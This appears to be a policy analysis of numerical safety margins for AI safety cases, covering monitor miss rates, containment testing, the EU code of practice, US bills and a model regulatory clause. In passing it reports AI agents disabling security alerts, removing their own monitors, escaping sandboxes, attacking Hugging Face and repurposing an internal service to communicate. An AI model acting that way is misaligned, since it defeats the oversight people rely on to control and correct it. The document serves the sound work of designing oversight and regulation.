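A requirement like this could make a safety case fail. If the company in the running example put the yearly chance of a serious incident from unanticipated causes at 0.05, its total would be about 0.06, three times the limit. To pass with its existing estimate of 0.01, it would have to argue that unanticipated causes together add no more than another 0.01.

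They only partly resolve the problem that companies with strong reasons to understate risk can understate a number too, as the Space Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 suggests. They answer that other people can see a number and criticise it. That works for a failure rate backed by test data, but it is harder to see how an auditor would show that a 1% allowance for unanticipated problems should have been 5%.

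They see the stakes as much higher, and think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates artificial superintelligence with the present level of understanding. They don't expect AI companies to find safeguards that would hold against such a system. If they are right, no plausible safety factor applied to a monitor's miss rate would make the project acceptable. They also reject the assumption, behind many margins, that failures happen at random. They argue that a defence covering 99% of the ways in may succeed only 1% of the time against a system that searches for gaps.

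A reader can reject this forecast and still accept the complaint about missing estimates. Even the people who made the forecast say that less extreme concerns would be enough to show the weaknesses.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, who work on system safety and law at York, have a different criticism of AI safety cases. They think AI researchers have borrowed the document without enough of the engineering process that is supposed to produce it. They read much of the AI literature as focused on whether developers can find dangerous behaviour in a finished model just before release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

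Without that process, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided. A required margin could make this worse. If the company in the running example learns at the end of development that it needs to get from 0.016 to 0.010, the easiest solution may be to revise an assumption. If it had considered the margin while designing the system, it could have separated the monitor from the machines an agent can reach.

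The DeepMind review gives some support to this concern. Its reviewers lacked the documents that would normally identify hazards, quantify risks and derive safety requirements from them. If those documents existed, DeepMind had not published them with its paper, so the reviewers could assess the argument but little of the work that should have come before it.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves the developer to argue how it meets them. A single factor for every model and monitor would fit badly with that approach. But Feakins and colleagues see promise in safety integrity levels, where an assessment of the hazard determines how much risk reduction a safeguard must provide. They acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about these levels.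 Still, requiring the levels would build a form of numerical margin into the design from the start.

The critique is strongest against a safety case written only for release, and applies less to OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, which covers training. Whether that proposal avoids paper safety depends on whether senior leaders ever use their veto.

### Robinson's call for redundancy

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He objected to the company's habit of releasing systems first and strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wanted safeguards closer to those used in nuclear power and aviation.

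Robinson asked for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" in an Atlantic essay quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In an October interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he explained that if an airport mechanic has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, other protections keep the mistake from causing a disaster. He said government could make such redundancy an expectation.

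He did not propose a number, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes his essay as more a criticism of culture than a call for rules. His proposal comes closest to the aviation rule against single failures. An assessor could apply it by asking whether one agent could remove its own monitor with an edit to one piece of code, as was possible in the October incidents.

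Robinson recognises that redundancy has a limit. AI companies are training models that are good at breaking out of sandboxes, and adding a third sandbox would not help much once a model is better at escaping than people are at containing it. Robinson says developers then have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing.

The nuclear comparison also depends on time. AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants* quotes Sofia Guerra, a supporter of nuclear energy, who says it is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and learning from what goes wrong. An AI company could copy a nuclear plant's layers in a few months and still lack the decades of learning. In response to Robinson, OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

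### Alternatives to a numerical margin

A developer could state its doubts in words, writing down what might be wrong with each important claim, how it had checked, and what it still didn't know. The DeepMind reviewers recommend adding the observations that would make the safety case invalid, such as signs of an ability that the argument assumes the model lacks. A written account avoids invented precision and can include problems that nobody knows how to quantify. Barrett and colleagues found that even an uncertain numerical exercise could improve an argument, so a developer can use both approaches together. But words alone don't set a limit on how much doubt is acceptable, and a company could fill several pages with minor doubts.

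British safety law often requires companies to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). As Feakins and colleagues explain, the person responsible for a risk may accept what remains when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a second network barrier would cut the company's annual risk of an incident from 0.01 to 0.005, and an incident costs $100 million. The barrier would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year. If it costs $1 million a year and "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company has to buy it, even though its safety case already meets the limit.

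The threefold allowance is a margin applied to cost instead of risk. An advantage of ALARP is that a company can't stop improving as soon as it meets a limit, but it still depends on an estimate of the risk. If the true risk were 0.05, halving it would be worth $2.5 million a year. ALARP also becomes hard to apply to extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity would then appear infinite, and they offer ALARP as a way to deal with this, but an infinite benefit would justify any cost, so someone would still have to decide where to stop.

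Limits on access reduce the harm a model can do even if its monitor is poor. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. In the running example, the company might remove credentials and tools that 15 of the 20 yearly attempts would need. Even if the monitor missed one in five of the remaining attempts, the risk would be 5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.01, the same as the original estimate, which assumed a monitor four times as good. This works only if the limits hold, and in September they did not hold completely. The limits also make agents much less useful for internal work, where employees want them to use the company's own systems.

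The remaining option is not to proceed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and during the September pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause can reduce the risk if the company uses it to look for weaknesses. If it learns nothing, it faces the same decision later, perhaps with more pressure from competitors. Collman and colleagues criticise Anthropic for removing a commitment to plan its finances for a pause, and a company that can't afford to stop has a strong reason to judge its own evidence sufficient.

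### When each position is strongest

The argument for requiring a numerical margin is strongest when the developer has good test data, the harm is severe, and the likely errors are no larger than the margin. It also depends on an outsider being able to check the estimate. The case for using the full risk assessment without a further margin is better if independent analysts have already modelled the main uncertainties and the regulator's limit allows for the rest. Best estimates are most useful when a company has to choose between designs, especially when rejecting a new safeguard would leave a worse one in use.

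The objection about unfounded numbers is strongest when the number of attempts is almost unknown, or when a model can change the safeguards themselves. Robinson's redundancy suits dangers from a single mistake or broken component, provided the layers are independent. The York approach is most useful early in development, while the company can still change the design, and ALARP works best where people can put a reasonable bound on the harm. Concerns about cost and competition are most persuasive for less dangerous models, or when there is evidence that a lot of work would move to riskier developers.

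Limiting a model's access makes most sense when the model can do its work without that access. The case for not proceeding is strongest when failure would be irreversible and no available test could show that the safeguards would hold. Collman, Rogero and Brewer believe that superintelligence meets both conditions. Someone who expects smaller, recoverable failures, or who thinks better tests will be developed in time, has more reason to choose one of the other approaches.

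## What do AI rules require now, and what could they add?

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which independent experts finished in July 2025, already calls for AI developers to use a safety margin. The provision is in the chapter on safety and security, and it leaves the size of the margin to the developer. American laws and proposals concentrate instead on published safety plans, outside checks and the power to stop a dangerous model.

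### The European margin clause

Companies that sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if its "systemic risks" are acceptable. These are harms on a very large scale, for example from a major cyberattack or from people losing control of a model. Each company writes its own acceptance criteria. Under Measure 4.1 it must then include a safety margin when it applies them, and the margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

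- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out a model's full abilities, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, including because they have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

The third item covers the October 2026 incidents at OpenAI, in which one agent switched off security alerts and another removed its own monitor. The second item could be more useful than it looks, because a regulator could ask a company to list its earlier estimates of coverage and miss rates next to what it later found, and to base its safety margin on the comparison.

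However, the code sets no minimum margin and no method for setting one. It also lets companies express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company could rate its risk "moderate", set its limit at "critical", and call the gap a margin. Nobody could then work out how many more actions the monitor would have to miss before the risk reached the limit.

Measure 7.2 partly makes up for this. Before releasing a model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report detailing the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The company in the running example, with an estimate of 0.01 serious incidents a year and a limit of 0.02, could list four conditions: containment fails more than 1 time in 50, the monitor misses more than 1 action in 10, coverage drops below about 95%, or the model makes more than 40 attempts a year. Any one of these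 would use up the margin. The AI Office would learn much more from this list than from the phrase "a factor of two", because officials could check six months later whether any of the four conditions had occurred.

### What the Commission can enforce

The code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 55 does not mention a safety margin. Providers can also show compliance in another adequate way, and Samwald and colleagues note that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

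Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't fine a company just for ignoring Measure 4.1. But a company that has signed the code would have trouble showing that it had assessed its risks properly if it reported no margin or couldn't explain the one it reported.

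The law is weaker before release because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the code go further by promising to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and not to continue development if the risk is unacceptable, but they commit to the full assessment only before release and after certain later changes. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased research model, so the Commission probably could not have demanded a margin for the evaluation they escaped from.

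### How companies describe their margins

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy both the European code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework mentions "appropriate safety margins" twice, once for judging whether to accept the remaining risk and once for approving a model. Its only example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. This sensibly brings in stronger safeguards earlier, but it does not help if those safeguards fail more often than OpenAI expects.

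The framework anticipates that monitoring will get worse. At its second tier for loss of control, a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At the third tier, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. The framework doesn't specify how much less credit a safety case should give monitoring once a model reaches either tier.

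A November 2025 framework document on METR's website (METR, 2025) lists "appropriate safety margins" as one of five features of its evaluation method. The buffers in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks also concern capability. Companies may give the AI Office more detail in private, since signatories have to show it their unredacted frameworks, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account. This makes vague frameworks a bigger problem, because a law that requires a company to follow its own framework won't impose a numerical margin unless the framework contains one.

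### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they apply safeguards, how they review whether these are adequate before release or extensive internal use, and how they use third parties to assess whether the safeguards are effective. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The law doesn't require a failure rate, a confidence level or a safety margin for the safeguards.

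SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that published a 5% miss rate for its monitoring after its own tests had shown 15% could be breaking this rule. It would be much harder to prove that a company's description of its monitoring as "robust" was false or misleading. As long as the law doesn't require companies to publish numbers, it may therefore discourage them from doing so.

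New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states already require safety frameworks and system cards, which report a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic also wants developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its framework, but has little basis for objecting to a monitor's miss rate if the framework sets no maximum.

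The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet all three commitments without estimating how often its safeguards fail. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

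### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their models, and would have to obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security. The department could issue an order if a model had subverted a monitoring mechanism, a description that may fit the October incidents. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

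In the running example, the bill would support the assumption that the company can stop the model after the monitor raises a flag, but it wouldn't make the monitor more likely to raise one. The bill might also not cover unreleased research models, the kind that prompted it. According to Anadolu Agency, it covers a company only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

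The bill has not become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce theirs.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its later proposals

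Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require outside evaluators to review developers and their models regularly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The department could do this only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not intervene over a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

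The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the number 50. If the company in the running example had a risk of 0.1 serious incidents a year, five times its limit, and each could kill hundreds, the chance of one in the next month would still be less than 1%. A judge might well decide that this was not imminent. The draft also reverses the usual burden of proof by making the government show that the system is dangerous, whereas a safety case makes the developer show that it is safe enough. A margin does not fit such a rule, because doubt about the safeguards would count in the developer's favour.

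Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since described the aim differently. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that courts should be able to stop a dangerously capable model if its safeguards are "insufficient" and an independent evaluator's findings support the request. That standard would be much closer to a margin rule if the bill defined "insufficient".

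On 30 November 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. InfoCom reports that the risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, which would close the gap in the European rules. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the fifth principle as letting regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. To apply this principle, regulators would have to measure the safeguards as well as the model.

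Amodei's outline also differs from the draft bill on state law. According to Baker Botts, the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. InfoCom reports that Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Some critics want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes one of them, Representative Greg Casar. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, which would make the size of a safety margin irrelevant for those systems.

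### OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Its leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards, starting with monitoring, at each capability threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants developers to agree in advance on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold requires. Agreeing in advance is a good idea, since a company that has already trained the model has a strong reason to accept whatever monitoring it already has.

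OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model considerably better at escaping from sandboxes without bringing it closer to the next threshold. The other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would have to detect this. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

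### Disclosure of the assumed reliabilities

At a minimum, a new rule could require companies to publish their assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators need developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. One such assumption is that a model will show early signs of a dangerous ability in time for testers to notice them before the ability itself appears.

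A useful disclosure about safeguards could be short. The company in the running example would report 1 containment failure in 100 attempts, 10 monitoring misses in 200 constructed actions, monitoring of all activity, and an expected 20 dangerous attempts a year. It would also state which versions it tested and how it counts attempts. Readers could then calculate that containment might fail up to 4.7% of the time and that the safety case might not hold.

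To check the disclosure, a regulator would need the test logs and a complete list of the places where the company runs its models. The list matters because a company can easily inflate its coverage figure. For example, a company that monitored 9 million harmless requests but not 1 million risky agent actions could truthfully report 90% coverage. The rule should therefore require separate figures for training, evaluations and internal use. A company could also report fewer attempts by leaving out those that the sandbox blocked or the model abandoned.

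### A stated confidence level

The next step is to require the company to show, at a confidence level the regulator chooses (such as 95%), that it meets its limit. Officials could check the arithmetic in an afternoon, but they would find it harder to know whether they had seen all the tests.

Suppose a sandbox really fails 5% of the time. It has a 4.85% chance of getting through 59 tests without a failure. But if the company runs ten separate batches of 59 and reports only the best, the chance that at least one batch is clean rises to 39%:

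1 − (1 − 0.0485)¹⁰ = 0.39

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering their trials before they start. An AI developer could register the number of tests, the definition of a failure and the prior before testing, and then report every batch. But the developer could still change the sandbox slightly after each bad batch and call it a new version. The regulator would have to see the earlier versions' results too, and ask what had changed.

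### An analysis of shared failures

Separate confidence levels for containment and monitoring do not show whether both could fail together. A rule could require the company to list everything that both depend on, such as servers, templates and staff accounts, and to show what happens when each one fails.

A regulator would need engineers who can read the configuration, and permission to break components in a test environment. It also matters who chooses the components, because a company that knew or suspected which ones would disable both safeguards could avoid them. Suppose 4 of 40 shared components would do so. If an assessor picked 10 of the 40 at random, the sample would have a 70% chance of including at least one of the 4. With 20, the chance would be about 95%.

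This works only for components on the list. Before July 2026, OpenAI would probably not have listed the internal service that its agents turned into a message board, because it did not expect agents to use the service that way. An assessor should therefore compare the list with real network traffic. A company could also pad the list with hundreds of trivial components, so that a random sample would rarely include a dangerous one.

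### Claim limits

A regulator could also reject any claim that the safeguards together fail less often than, say, 1 time in 1,000. This is the easiest of these rules to check, because an official only has to compare one figure in the safety case with the limit.

Applying the limit to the whole set of safeguards, rather than to each one, prevents a company from getting around it by dividing one safeguard into several. In the earlier example, three monitoring levels each passed on only what they found suspicious, and about 14% of dangerous actions never reached a person. If the limit were 1 in 10 per safeguard, a company could count the levels as three safeguards and claim that they all fail together 1 time in 1,000, which would be over 140 times too low.

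Adam Thierer, a policy analyst whom Reason interviewed about the kill switch bill, warns that regulation can create a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet and never exceed. This criticism applies especially to a claim limit, because a company gets no credit for doing better than the limit. Setting stricter limits for less-tested safeguards would give companies some reason to keep testing.

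### Independent tests of safeguards

None of these rules shows whether the company's test cases were too easy, so an outsider would have to run new ones. The regulator would need cases the company has not seen and qualified testers with access to the real safeguards.

The test would also need to include enough actions. Suppose a company claims that its monitor misses 5% of them, but the true rate is 10%. If the tester rejects the claim when the monitor misses at least 10 of 100 actions, a monitor with a 5% miss rate would fail about 3% of the time, but this one would pass 45% of the time. With 200 actions and a threshold of 16 misses, it would pass only about 14% of the time.

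Testing also takes time. If each escape attempt lasts an hour, 299 in a row take about twelve and a half days. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable model helps to improve its successors would allow enough time for this. Even the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try would be just long enough, and testers could run far more attempts by using many sandboxes at once.

A company could choose a lenient tester or narrow the scope to exclude anything embarrassing. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident. The regulator should therefore assign the tester and set the scope, perhaps charging the developer a fee. A model might still recognise the test, so some of the cases should come from recorded real activity.

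### Recalculation after an incident

The strictest rule would require a company to stop after a safeguard fails, recalculate the risk and resume only if the risk is still within the limit. The European code already has a milder version. A signatory must reassess its framework, but need not pause while doing so, if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are unacceptable, or if its safeguards have become much less effective.

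To enforce a pause, a regulator would need prompt incident reports, activity logs that the company can't alter, and a way to verify that the run has stopped. Lawyers would argue most about what counts as an incident, because a company could describe an escape as a misconfiguration, part of a hacking exercise, or an event at a contractor. All three descriptions would have been accurate in the Irregular case, where a model exploited a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise.

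A rule that requires an expensive pause after every escape also gives companies a reason not to look for escapes, since the company with the weakest monitoring will have the fewest pauses. The rule can offset this by raising the calculated risk when monitoring coverage is low, and by making the discovery of an unmonitored area a reason to pause as well.

### A model clause

The following clause combines these rules, using illustrative numbers. A "covered activity" is any training run, evaluation or use of a model that the developer can't show to be incapable of causing a serious incident.

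1. A developer may start or continue a covered activity only if the risk under paragraph 2 is at or below the acceptance limit.
2. The developer calculates the expected number of serious incidents a year from the number of dangerous attempts, the failure rates of its safeguards and their coverage. It uses the higher of two results: the 95th percentile of the risk, and the risk if all the safeguards together fail 1 time in 1,000.
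3. Before testing, the developer registers its method and definitions with the regulator. Afterwards it publishes its assumptions and reports every test. It counts blocked and abandoned attempts.
4. An assessor appointed by the regulator tests the safeguards with new cases, and disables half of the components that they share, chosen at random.
5. If containment fails outside a planned test, or the developer discovers a covered activity without working monitoring, it pauses that activity within 24 hours and informs the regulator. It may resume once it has found the cause and the assessor has confirmed a new calculation. If the old figures gave the failure a probability below 5%, the developer may not reuse the tests behind them.

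Here is how the company in the running example would do under the first two paragraphs. The ranges come from the two priors used earlier, and the regulator would have to choose one of those priors.

| Version of the company | 95th percentile of the risk | Risk at a joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, 20 attempts a year | 0.043 to 0.054 | 0.020 | Fails |
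| 600 containment tests, 20 attempts a year | 0.022 to 0.024 | 0.020 | Narrowly fails |
| 600 containment tests, 10 attempts a year | 0.011 to 0.012 | 0.010 | Passes |
| The same, but with 90% coverage | 0.028 to 0.030 | 0.010 | Fails |

The company can pass by testing containment more thoroughly and removing credentials and tools that half of the attempts would need. Testing alone won't be enough if the company discovers that a tenth of its activity is unmonitored.

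Suppose the third version of the company goes ahead, and the model escapes on its third dangerous attempt of the year. The monitor catches it and nobody is harmed. Under paragraph 5 the company still has to pause. If it instead added the year's three attempts to its 600 tests, the observed failure rate would rise from 1% to 1.16% (7 failures in 603 attempts), and the safety case would hardly change. That would be a mistake, because a large number of tests can outweigh the first real evidence that those tests were unrepresentative.

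The last sentence of paragraph 5 prevents this. If containment really failed 1 time in 100, the chance of an escape within three attempts would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. This is below 5%, so the company may not reuse its old containment tests. Without them it has one failure in three attempts, which gives an expected failure rate of 37.5% with a Jeffreys prior, and its mean risk is:

10 attempts × 0.375 × 0.052 = 0.2 serious incidents a year

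That is ten times the limit. The company has to find out how the model escaped, fix the flaw and retest the sandbox with better test cases. If the model had escaped only on its tenth attempt, the chance of an escape by then would have been almost 10% under the old figures. The company would still have had to pause and find the cause, but it could have kept its old tests.

The pauses would be rare if the company's estimate was right. With ten attempts a year and a 1% failure rate, there would be one escape every ten years on average. If the true failure rate were 10%, the company would have to pause about once a year, which would be a strong sign that the estimate was wrong. The clause does not require a pause each time the monitor misses something inside a working sandbox, because the company already expects the monitor to miss 1 action in 20.

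The number of attempts remains the clause's weakest point. The company passes because it expects 10 attempts instead of 20, but a regulator can check that figure only against logs, where the most skilful attempts may look like ordinary work. An assessor could restore the removed tools in a test environment and see whether the attempts return. If they did, that would support the claim that removing the tools reduced attempts, but not the exact figure of 10.

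The European Commission might be able to adopt much of this without a new law. The code is meant to be interpreted in line with guidance from the AI Office, so the office could explain what it considers an "appropriate" margin and which details it expects in a Model Report. Guidance could probably cover the confidence level and the disclosures for released models, but a duty to pause a training run that may never lead to a product would almost certainly need legislation. In the United States, the first two paragraphs could be used to define "insufficient safeguards" in a federal bill that would let courts block models on those grounds.
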